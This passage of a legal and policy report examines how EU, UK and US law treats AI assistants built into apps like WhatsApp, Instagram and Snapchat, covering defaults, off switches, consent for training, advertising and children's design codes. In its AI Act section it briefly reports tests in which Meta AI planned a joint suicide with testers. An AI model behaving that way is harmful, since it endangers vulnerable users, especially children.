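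In its advice on account settings, the Commission observes that users tend not to change defaults, so the defaults drive behaviour. It wants minors' accounts to start at the highest level of protection, with autoplay, location sharing and most notifications off. It says platforms should not entice minors to loosen these settings and should consider removing some features from minors' accounts altogether.

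Separate passages cover chatbots and other AI features. Platforms should assess the risks to minors before making AI features available, and adding generative AI to a service counts as a significant change that calls for a new risk review. Platforms should publish the outcome of these reviews. AI features should not activate automatically, and platforms should not encourage minors to use them. The features should be easy to turn off, and it should be clear when they are on. Throughout a conversation, a visible warning in language children understand should tell them that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person and that its answers can be wrong. Minors and their guardians should both be able to opt out of chatbots.

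The Commission also says that chatbots "should not be displayed prominently" and that platforms should not suggest them as contacts or group them with the people a minor knows.

| What the Commission recommends | My AI in Snapchat | Meta AI on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic activation | In the chat list of every account since April 2023 | Available to teenagers by default, but replies only when asked |
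| No prominent place, and none among friends | Appears in the list of friends' chats | Shares the search field |
| Minors can turn it off | Free users can unpin it or clear it from the list | No off switch |
| Guardians can opt out | Parents can stop it replying | Parents can only make it stricter |

Neither product fully meets the Commission's recommendations, and My AI's place in the chat list is almost exactly what the Commission warns against. My AI shows its safety warning on first use, but the Commission wants the warning to remain visible. The Commission also opposes using chatbots to nudge minors towards purchases, so if My AI shows European teenagers the sponsored links that Utah describes, it does not meet that recommendation either.

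Some of the Commission's wording is unclear. "Not activated automatically" suggests that a chatbot should be off by default, while an option to "opt out" suggests that it may be on. The two are consistent if a chatbot can be present but inactive, which is roughly how Meta describes its own. The Commission also does not define "prominently".

The Act's platform rules also may not cover Snapchat's chat list, because it is private messaging. But the Commission's advice against grouping chatbots with a minor's contacts would make little sense if it never applied where apps list contacts, so the Commission probably regards My AI as part of Snapchat's platform. This argument is harder to make for WhatsApp, because the Commission has expressly excluded private messaging there.

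### The legal weight of the guidelines

The guidelines, unlike Article 28 itself, are not binding. The Commission calls them a "significant and meaningful benchmark" and commits to applying them when judging a platform's compliance. National regulators may follow them but don't have to. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively, and a platform that follows every recommendation could still be in breach.

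Meta could therefore leave its assistant as it is and argue that its other protections are enough. The guidelines leave room for this argument because they say that not every measure will suit every platform. Meta would have to explain why stricter answers, topic lists for parents and an alert about self-harm achieve what an off switch would. That would be hard to show for teenagers who don't want the assistant, or whose parents have never set up supervision.

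5Rights' *Final DSA guidelines deliver historic win for children's rights online* reports that, after the Commission consulted on a draft, the final version "substantially strengthened" the passages on AI by adding the risk assessment before release, the rule against automatic activation and the warnings. It also reports a rule that AI cannot replace people as the main source of support for young users. 5Rights, a children's rights charity, credits its own campaign for these changes. Other groups also took part in the consultation, and 5Rights does not quote the earlier wording, so it is hard to judge how much it achieved alone. It also writes that AI tools "must" undergo assessment and "cannot" activate automatically, where the Commission wrote "should".

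No platform appears to have changed an assistant because of the guidelines. Meta removed AI characters for teenagers six months after the Commission adopted the guidelines, but it gave another reason and left the assistant in place. In October 2025 the Commission questioned Snapchat, YouTube, Apple and Google about protecting minors, mainly about age checks and access to drugs, vapes and harmful content. Its later cases against TikTok and Meta focused on addictive design. According to 5Rights, the guidelines provide for a review after a year, which could define "prominently" and name the kinds of chatbot that must start switched off.

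### American law

The United States has no general law on interface design, so the FTC relies on its power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

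The most relevant American example is Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million to settle two FTC cases. In one, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over dark patterns that led players to make unwanted purchases. The other included an unfairness charge, because Fortnite had live voice and text chat on by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers, some of whom bullied and harassed them. Epic's staff had urged it to make voice chat opt-in. Epic eventually added an off switch, but the FTC said players had trouble finding it. The settlement requires Epic to keep both kinds of chat off for minors until a teenager, or the parent of a younger child, agrees.

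In its case against Epic, the FTC treated a default as an unfair practice in itself, and the remedy was an opt-in that lets teenagers decide. The same theory would apply to an embedded chatbot if the FTC could show comparable injury. A button that merely annoys an adult would not meet the substantial injury requirement. In one respect a chatbot company has less of an excuse than Epic, because the harmful words come from its own product and not from a stranger. But Epic settled, so no court tested the theory.

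The FTC enforces a separate law on subscriptions, which requires a company to disclose the terms clearly and obtain express consent before charging people for a subscription that continues until they cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. This law might support an American case about Copilot's price rise, but the case would have to establish that a subscriber's original consent did not cover a new feature at a higher price.

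California's privacy law goes further on consent, providing that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". It defines a dark pattern by its substantial effect on people's autonomy or choice, and the state's regulations require a choice that protects privacy to be as easy to make as one that does not. In March 2025 the California privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website let visitors accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them.

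The rule invalidates consent obtained through dark patterns, but it does not say when a company needs consent. California mostly allows companies to use personal data until people object, but it requires consent in certain cases, such as selling the data of someone under 16 or sharing it for targeted advertising. A chatbot that passed a 14-year-old's messages to advertisers might therefore need valid consent, while simply displaying a chatbot on the screen would not.

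### Influence through defaults and conversation

In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that work on dark patterns has concentrated on visible tricks, while generative AI influences people through default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation. They borrow the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale, who uses it for deception that is part of how a technology normally works. A chatbot can influence people by being friendly, easy to use and always available, without any misleading button. The three researchers also observe that building chatbots into software people already use speeds up adoption by making everyone aware of them.

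This criticism is only partly right about the law. Recital 67 mentions defaults, and the guidelines on minors start from the fact that people rarely change them. The Epic case and the findings on autoplay also concerned defaults. The criticism is more accurate about Article 25. The Commission's only fine under that article was for a badge, which anyone could photograph as evidence, whereas people who never look for a setting leave no evidence that they were misled.

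The three Maastricht University researchers suggest auditing AI products over time instead of relying on static screenshots. Beignon and colleagues built their catalogue of imposed AI features largely from screenshots, which can show that a button is large but not that it came back after an update. For an embedded assistant, an auditor could open several accounts, refuse everything that can be refused, and record for six months how often the app suggests the assistant again. The Dutch case also depended on how the app behaved over time, because the fault was visible only to someone who left the feed and returned.

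The paper presents no experiment, and most of it concerns what happens once people are talking to a chatbot, such as growing emotional dependence. It also argues that users take part in their own deception by treating the machine as a person, an idea it admits may seem harsh, and suggests that recognising this could help them regain control. That awareness might help a teenager stop confiding in My AI, but it has little to offer someone who doesn't want My AI in their chat list at all.

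### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission plans a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and other practices that it thinks existing consumer law handles badly. It consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but does not seem to have published it by early December.

The new law could fill the gaps in Article 25, depending on what the Commission proposes. It would need to cover messaging services, email and office programs as well as online platforms, and to address choices that companies never offer, which a ban on distorting choices does not reach. Some legal scholars want the Commission to have the power to add to the consumer directive's blacklist of practices that are always illegal. A regulator does not have to prove that a blacklisted practice affected anybody's decision.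 If the list included adding an AI assistant to an existing service without a free off switch, the dispute over whether a missing setting can be a default would no longer matter.

Such an entry would be difficult to draft. Spelling correction and suggested replies also rely on AI, and few people would want a separate switch for each. Google could also comply by pointing to Gmail's smart features setting, which turns off Gemini along with the sorted inbox. The entry would therefore have to require that users who refuse the assistant keep the functions they had before it was added.

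The Digital Services Act took 38 months from the Commission's proposal in December 2020 to full application in February 2024. If the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in January 2027 and it took as long, it would apply from March 2030, five years after the blue circle reached Europe.

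## The AI Act and data-protection law

The Digital Fairness Act is years away, and the Digital Services Act does not cover private messaging. The AI Act, however, covers AI systems in almost any kind of product, and the GDPR covers any company that processes people's data, so both apply to Meta AI in WhatsApp and Gemini in Gmail. Neither law gives people the right to remove an assistant. The GDPR gives them some say over how a company uses their words, but for AI training this has mostly meant a chance to object.

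### What the AI Act bans

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 5 bans some practices outright, and two of the bans could concern an embedded assistant. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

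Either ban applies only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour, whether or not the company intended this, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are.

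Almost every part of the AI Act's ban on manipulation is hard to apply to the WhatsApp button. The manipulation has to come from the AI system, and Meta could say that the blue circle is only a way of opening it. A regulator might respond by treating the button and the model as one product, and might also count messages sent accidentally from the search bar as distortion. But the harm from such a message is that Meta receives a friend's name, which is a nuisance and a small loss of privacy. For someone who never opens the assistant, the harm is an unwanted circle on the screen, and the lack of an off switch makes that annoyance permanent but not significant in the Act's sense.

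The ban on exploiting age comes closer to applying, but to how the assistant behaves after a user opens it. Suppose a 14-year-old starts by asking Meta AI about homework, then confides in it every evening and gradually stops talking to friends. If the assistant encouraged a dependence that an adult would more easily resist, and the child came to harm, Article 5 could apply. The conversations in which Meta AI planned a joint suicide with Common Sense's testers would be strong evidence that such harm is likely. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant exploited the child's age, and did not just give dangerous answers. If the regulator succeeded, Meta would have to change how the assistant behaves or stop offering it to children, and adding an off switch would not be enough.

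The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems. The amendments added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. They did not change the two older bans.

### What the AI Act requires companies to tell people

Under Article 50, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the amendments did not change. The amendments gave companies with generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty in the same article to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

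Meta AI meets the first duty easily because its name identifies it as AI. My AI also has "AI" in its name, but it appears among a user's friends, and a 13-year-old may not find it obvious that it is an AI, even if an adult would. Under the Act's preamble, companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of their age. A notice on first use would probably still satisfy Article 50, but the Commission's guidelines on minors call for a warning that stays visible.

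Article 50 of the AI Act does not protect people whose words reach an assistant through someone else. If Daniel forwards Ruth's message about her diagnosis to Meta AI, Ruth has not dealt with the AI herself, so the article does not require anyone to tell her that the AI received her message.

No provision of the Act gives people a right to switch off an assistant in a product they use. The closest is Article 14, under which whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it and to halt it with a "stop" button. This applies, for example, to a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants. A general chatbot in a messaging app is not normally high-risk, and the amendments have put off most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's approach to ordinary chatbots is based on the assumption that people who know they are talking to a machine can stop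 talking to it, but stopping does not remove the chatbot's button from the app.

### Consent and legitimate interests

Meta can argue that it must process a question to answer it, but that hardly justifies using the text for training or advertising, which need their own legal ground. The dispute over those uses is usually between consent and legitimate interests, a ground that lets a company use data for its own reasons unless people's rights outweigh those reasons.

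| | Consent | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| If the user does nothing | The company may not use the data | The company may use the data |
| What the company must show | The user's valid agreement | A lawful interest, no less intrusive way to serve it, and a fair balance with people's rights |
| How the user stops it | By withdrawing consent, which must be as easy as giving it | By objecting, which the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons |
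| Health and other sensitive data | Allowed with explicit consent | Not enough alone |

The choice of legal ground therefore sets the default. This probably affects more people than anything in a company's privacy notice, because the evidence on defaults suggests that most people will do nothing whichever ground the company chooses. The GDPR calls for particular care in balancing a company's interests against those of a child, but it does not rule out legitimate interests as a ground for processing children's data.

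Meta first relied on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising, until the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, rejected this in January 2023 and fined the company €390 million. Meta then claimed legitimate interests, but in July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice found that users' rights outweighed Meta's interest in advertising based on extensive tracking. By the end of the year the company was asking for consent, with a paid version as the alternative. In September 2025 ICO (2025) welcomed Meta's decision to ask British users for consent, and said that targeting them with ads as part of the standard terms was "not in line with UK law".

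Users waited years for that change, which shows that the legal basis a company first chooses may not survive a challenge. For AI training, by contrast, regulators and courts have so far let Meta include everyone by default.

### Data protection by default

Article 25 is the GDPR provision closest to a rule about default settings. It requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. In September 2023 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches involving children's data, including making children's accounts public by default.

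The article matters little if a user never presses the button, but it matters more once someone has written to the assistant. Meta needs the text only briefly to answer a question. Keeping it to improve a model involves more data and longer storage, and a user who does nothing has not agreed to either.

Meta could reply that improving its AI is a separate purpose, and that conversations are necessary for it. That reply is hard to rebut using Article 25 alone, because necessity is judged against each purpose and the company names its purposes. A regulator could object to particular excesses, such as keeping names attached to conversations that the company only needs in anonymous form. But the legal ground still determines whether training may begin without the user's agreement.

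Group chats are a more promising case for the article. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting, which keeps members' messages away from AI features, is off by default. Ruth could argue that this default exposes her health data to a use she does not expect. Meta would answer that Daniel chose to send her words. No regulator seems to have ruled on this argument.

### Training on Europeans' posts and chats

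In June 2024 Meta postponed its plans to train AI on European users' data after regulators intervened. ICO (2024) reported in September that Meta had made it simpler to object, given people longer to do so and decided to resume its plans in Britain. In its *Response to Open Rights Group 25 September 2024* (2024), a letter to a digital-rights charity, the ICO said that it had not approved the processing and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate its own compliance. The training covered users aged 18 and over.

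Meta announced the EU version in April 2025. The company would train on adults' public posts and comments from Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with Meta AI, but not on private messages to friends and family. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and set 27 May as the start date. It said it would honour every objection, including those sent the year before.

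The objection form gives users a working control, which the WhatsApp button does not. An objection stops future training but does not reliably remove what a model has already learned, including from people who missed the notice and objected late. It also covers only the objector's own account. Meta says it may still process information about people who object, or who don't use its products, when somebody else mentions them in a public post or shares a photo of them.

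### The Cologne ruling

The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI, that no less intrusive method would be equally effective, and that, given Meta's safeguards, this interest outweighed users' interests. Meta would use only posts that anyone could already read and that search engines could find. It had told users about the plan, and they could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or making them private.

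The court accepted that the posts would include sensitive facts, some about people who had never agreed to their publication. It reasoned that Meta, like a search engine, did not have to act on these facts until the person concerned asked. It also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act because Meta was not linking data about the same person from different services.

The ruling was an important but narrow win for Meta. Judges in emergency proceedings make only a provisional assessment, and the decision cannot be appealed. The reasoning also depends on the posts being public. Conversations with Meta AI are not public, and search engines cannot find them, so the court's most persuasive reason does not apply to them. The court's expectations of users are another weak point. Many people will have skimmed the notice or never opened the email, but the court considered their silence tolerable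 because they had a chance to object.

Other decisions in 2025 favoured Meta. The Irish regulator let the training go ahead after Meta improved its notices and objection form, and asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner dropped plans for an emergency order soon after the Cologne ruling. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request to stop the training, ruling that the matter was not urgent. There appears to be no ruling after a full trial or from the EU's Court of Justice.

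In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, provided people have an unconditional right to object. The change does not seem to have become law by early December 2026. It would strengthen the right to object, since companies can sometimes refuse objections now, but it would also confirm that they may train AI on personal data by default.

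### AI chats and advertising

Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking then sees hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. WhatsApp conversations count only if the user has linked that account to their other Meta accounts. People could adjust their advertising preferences, but the only way to exclude their AI chats altogether was not to use the assistant.

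The change did not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea when it took effect. Meta doesn't seem to have explained why, but given the legal history above, the reason in Europe may be that the company would probably need consent. As a result, the same question to the assistant can lead to an advertisement for an American user but not for an Irish one.

### Complaints about training by default

Training on users' data by default is also common outside Meta. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, studied about 2.5 million posts made between December 2022 and July 2024 on r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum on chatbots. They trained a classifier that found 30,240 posts about security and privacy. They read 440 of these closely to identify users' concerns, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label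 the rest.

Many users complained that training on their data was on by default and that they had to opt out. One found the option "automatically checked yes". Others could not find the setting, or found that it had been renamed since the guides were written. Some reported that features stopped working properly after they opted out, and suspected that the company had done this deliberately. One user wondered whether Meta AI had been trained on WhatsApp chats.

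People do make this complaint, but the study has no count of how many. The complaint falls under transparency and control, a category that made up about 11% of the security and privacy posts. That is roughly 3,400 posts, or one in 750 of all those the researchers collected. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users, and they had sought the chatbot out, unlike people who find one in a messaging app.

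A low number of complaints proves little about whether users accept a default, since people who never discover it do not complain about it. Ali and colleagues also found that some users felt resigned and treated handing over their data as unavoidable. Such users would not fill in an objection form, so a company relying on legitimate interests would treat them the same as people who are happy to help train its model.

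### Muse and the British regulators

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, in the United States in September 2026, in Britain on 24 November and in the EU on 7 December. Besides answering questions, Muse can carry out tasks such as sending an email, booking travel or buying a present. Meta is presenting privacy as a centrepiece of the product. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) calls this a major shift for a company built on customer data.

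Three British regulators published statements or guidance on AI agents on the day Meta Muse launched in Britain. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said that companies must build privacy into such products "from the outset". Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme for monitoring and reporting. The mention of the wider public matters because an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what other people wrote to that user. The statement does not explain what control those people would have.

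The consumer regulator was more specific, saying that suppliers must make clear what follows from giving an agent more access or more freedom to act, and must let people control both easily (CMA, 2026). It had spent several weeks talking to Meta, which changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, and discussions were continuing. The CMA urged people to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards and, with the ICO, suggested that they could start in the most limited mode. This is sensible advice, but a cautious default would save users the work.

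The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) deals with financial services and covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, and warns that some may need its authorisation. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse cannot yet read bank statements or balances in Britain.

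The statements were better timed than the ICO's investigation of My AI, which began only after every Snapchat user had the chatbot. But all three regulators were considering people who choose to use an agent, and none of the statements covers an assistant added to an app without the user asking for it.

Muse does not appear to be on by default. Adults can use it for free through its app, its website or, in Britain, WhatsApp (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*). In its advice, the CMA assumes that people sign up. Muse then needs further permissions. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that connecting a shop, letting the agent read an inbox and approving a purchase are separate steps, and that Muse must ask before each purchase even if the shopper has saved a payment card.

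KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* describes Muse as an app and a WhatsApp chat. It remains unclear whether WhatsApp users who never asked for the chat can see a way to open it. If Meta put Muse in everyone's chat list, it would appear there by default, even though users would have to opt in to its capabilities.

According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), the EU version has one setting for what Muse can read from a connected account and another for whether conversations help improve Meta's models. The GDPR's idea of granularity calls for separate choices like these, although it is unclear whether the training setting is on or off by default. Meta also says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. People choose to install Muse and can limit it in several ways, while Meta's older assistant in WhatsApp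 still cannot be turned off.

### The right to ask for a human

In July 2026, Irish radio reported that shoppers would soon have a right to human help in place of a chatbot, under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing (Wilson, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*). The report does not name the law, but it is almost certainly the 2023 directive on financial services that consumers buy at a distance. Countries had to apply that directive from 19 June 2026, and a finance ministry would naturally handle it.

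That directive covers only financial products, such as loans, insurance and investments, that people buy online or by phone, not ordinary shopping. Where a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the customer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The company has to provide someone who speaks the language of the contract information. Other EU laws on particular financial products take priority where they have their own rules.

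Article 22 of the GDPR, which predates the AI Act, also lets people ask a human to review certain decisions that a machine made alone and that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right covers only decisions, so it does not apply to a chatbot that just answers questions.

The 2023 directive seems to be the closest EU law comes to a right to refuse AI, but it doesn't require any AI to be removed from the screen. Someone buying travel insurance through an insurer's chatbot on WhatsApp could ask to speak to a person at the insurer, but Meta AI's blue circle would stay in the corner of the chat list. The directive also addresses a different problem. A customer with a question about a policy needs an answer, so the company has to pay staff to give it. People who don't want Meta AI in WhatsApp aren't asking for a replacement, and an off switch would cost Meta much less than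 a call centre.

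## Children's design codes in Britain and the United States

Under European law, a 14-year-old has no more right than an adult to remove an unwanted assistant from a messaging app. Britain and several American states have gone further for minors by adopting design codes, which are rules on how companies must build online services that children use. The British code came first, and California copied much of it. Both codes are clearer about what companies may do with children's data than about which features they may put on the screen. The newer American laws on chatbots and minors mostly require warnings.

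### The British Children's Code

The Children's Code came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to conform. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) sets out the code's 15 standards for apps, games, websites and connected toys that process personal data and that people under 18 in Britain are likely to use. The code covers services aimed at children, such as homework apps, and general services that children use, such as WhatsApp and Snapchat.

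The first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration when a company designs a service. In the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children’s code*, this includes protecting children from commercial exploitation, supporting their health and development, recognising the role of parents, and giving due weight to the child's own views. These aims can conflict, for example when a parent wants to know what a 15-year-old asks a chatbot and the 15-year-old wants privacy.

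The seventh standard requires settings to be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Until a child changes a setting, the ICO's *7. Default settings* allows the company to use the child's data only as needed to provide the service. The child has to switch on each optional use separately.

The code's standard on parental controls does not require companies to offer them, so an assistant that parents cannot switch off does not breach it. Companies that do offer controls must explain them to the child and show an obvious sign while a parent is monitoring the child. Meta shows parents lists of the topics their teenagers raise with its assistant, which seems to fit the standard because the teenagers can see the lists too.

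The thirteenth standard concerns nudge techniques, design features that lead people towards the option the designer prefers. Companies may not use them to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections. The ICO's *13. Nudge techniques* gives the example of a low-privacy option that takes one click while the high-privacy alternative takes six.

The code is a statutory code of practice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that it creates no obligations of its own, so breaching it is not in itself illegal. But the ICO must take the code into account when it judges whether a service complied with data-protection law, and courts must do so where it is relevant. A company that ignores the code will therefore find it harder to show that it complied with the law. If the ICO finds a serious breach of data-protection law itself, it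 can fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Parliament has since written part of this approach into law. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which covers data protection by design and by default. Since 5 February 2026, online services that children are likely to use have had to consider "children's higher protection matters" when they choose their safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *UK's Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection provisions* lists two of these matters: how best to protect and support children who use the service, and the fact that children merit specific protection. The ICO's *Using children's information* says that companies already conforming to the code are likely to comply, so the new duty mainly adds legal force rather than new content. According to the ICO's *Children and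 the UK GDPR*, the regulator updated its wider guidance on children's data on 15 May 2026 to reflect the Act.

### The code applied to an assistant that cannot be removed

In a hypothetical case, Maya is 14 and lives in Leeds. An update to her messaging app adds an AI assistant to the search bar and a button for it to the main screen, and she has no setting to remove either. The assistant replies only when she writes to it. The company keeps her questions to improve its models, tailors answers to her profile and location, and sends her a weekly notification suggesting things to ask.

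The standard on connected toys does not apply to her. The other 14 do.

| Standard | What the company would have to do | Could it remove the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Make Maya's interests a primary consideration in the design | Possibly |
| Impact assessment | Assess and reduce the risks to children from the data processing | Possibly, as a way to reduce a risk |
| Age-appropriate application | Establish her age, or protect every user as if they were a child | No |
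| Transparency | Explain what happens to her words, briefly and when she first writes | No |
| Detrimental use | Avoid uses of her data that are known to harm children | No |
| Policies | Enforce its own age limits and rules | No |
| Default settings | Leave training and tailoring off until she turns them on | No |
| Data minimisation | Collect only what it needs to answer her, and give her separate choices over each part of the service | Arguably |
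| Data sharing | Have a compelling reason to pass her questions to another company | No |
| Geolocation | Leave location off | No |
| Parental controls | Tell her about any that exist | No |
| Profiling | Leave it off without a compelling reason | No |
| Nudge techniques | Stop steering her into giving data the app does not need | Arguably, for the search bar |
| Online tools | Give her an easy way to see and delete her data | No |

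The standard on default settings would have the largest effect. The ICO distinguishes a service's core from its additional elements, and companies need not offer a setting for data that the core needs. Maya's app is for messaging, so the assistant is an additional element. The ICO has warned that it will look very carefully at companies that claim otherwise. Settings for a feature added in an update must start at high privacy, so when the assistant arrives, the company should not be training on Maya's questions or tailoring answers to her profile.

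The data minimisation standard has the best wording for anyone who wants an off switch. It requires companies to give children separate choices over "which elements they wish to activate", and Maya cannot keep the assistant inactive and out of sight. The company could reply that she activates it by typing a question. That reply fails if she types a friend's name into the search bar and sends it to the assistant by mistake, because the standard allows data collection only for elements in which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged". But the company could fix this by separating search from the assistant, without removing the assistant's button.

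The code does not cover the weekly notification. The ICO treats general notifications as outside the code if they go to all users without using personal data to target them. The code would apply if the company sent Maya the same message because she is 14 or because she had not tried the assistant yet, though she would find it equally annoying either way. The company would then have to leave such notifications off by default, since the app works without them. The button is like the general notification, since it appears for everyone and uses none of her personal data.

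The strongest argument for removal combines best interests with the impact assessment. In *The Children's code and children's online privacy*, the ICO tells the public that protecting children's information might involve "restricting or removing certain higher-risk features". If Maya's company could not otherwise reduce a serious risk, the ICO could press it to take the assistant away from children. But the ICO would need evidence of a risk from the use of data, and in the My AI case it accepted a better risk assessment. In its guidelines on minors, which are also not binding, the European Commission asks directly for a way to opt out of chatbots. Under the British code, Maya could still have an assistant that she can't remove, even if it learns nothing about her and never prompts her.

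### British plans for chatbots

The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, regulates harmful content regardless of whose data is involved. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers services where users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and pornography services. The Act therefore does not cover a standalone chatbot that writes its own answers without searching the live internet. As a result, in 2026 Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

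*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026) announces a consultation on how to close these gaps. The British culture and digital ministry opened it on 8 December. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close the gaps, and it expects to put regulations to Parliament in 2027. Companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. A company could meet these duties without letting anyone remove its chatbot, because they concern what the chatbot produces.

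The government's plans for minors do not include an off switch either. The science and technology ministry announced the plans in July in *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), its response to a consultation that drew more than 116,000 people. Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on users under 18, and experts will advise on the length and frequency of the breaks. Minors will be barred from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots will not be able to offer them sexual role-play. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt. A general assistant in a social app would probably be covered, but the government has yet to write the definitions.

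In the same document, the government adopted default-off rules for other features. Social media companies will have to switch off autoplay and personalised feeds for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can turn them back on. The chatbot plans include no such rules.

According to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government plans to ban most social media for under-16s from spring 2027, following an Australian model that included Instagram and Snapchat, but does not intend to include WhatsApp. A British 14-year-old would then lose Snapchat's My AI and Meta AI on Instagram along with the apps themselves, but would keep WhatsApp and its blue Meta AI button.

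### California's act and the injunctions

California's legislature unanimously passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, drawing on the British code. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Companies must set children's privacy settings to a high level by default unless they can show a compelling reason why a different setting is in children's best interests. The act also banned dark patterns that lead children to give more personal data than the service needs, to give up privacy protections, or to do anything the company has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being. The ban on leading children into detrimental actions could have applied to an AI assistant whose design drew a child into harmful conversations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional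 one.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. A federal judge blocked all of it in September 2023, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the block only for the requirement that companies report on and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, and for the provisions tied to it. The court considered this requirement a regulation of speech because companies would have had to give the state their opinions about content. It sent the rest back to the judge.

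The judge blocked the whole act again in March 2025, this time reasoning that the act's coverage depended on content because it applied to services children are likely to use. Every provision therefore needed the strictest justification, according to the ruling.

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lifted most of that second block on 12 March. NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole rather than its use against a particular company, so it had to show the court the full range of what the law covers and that a substantial share of it is unconstitutional. It had not done so. The three judges also lifted the block on the requirement to estimate users' ages, partly because a company can avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections meant for children.

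The judges kept the block on the dark-pattern ban and on four rules about using children's data because the wording was too vague for companies to know what it prohibited. "Materially detrimental" could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and a company with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction. The state argued that family courts regularly apply a "best interests" test. The judges answered that a family court looks at one child's circumstances, whereas a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service. The British code uses the same phrase, but the vagueness matters less there because no company pays a penalty for breaching the code alone.

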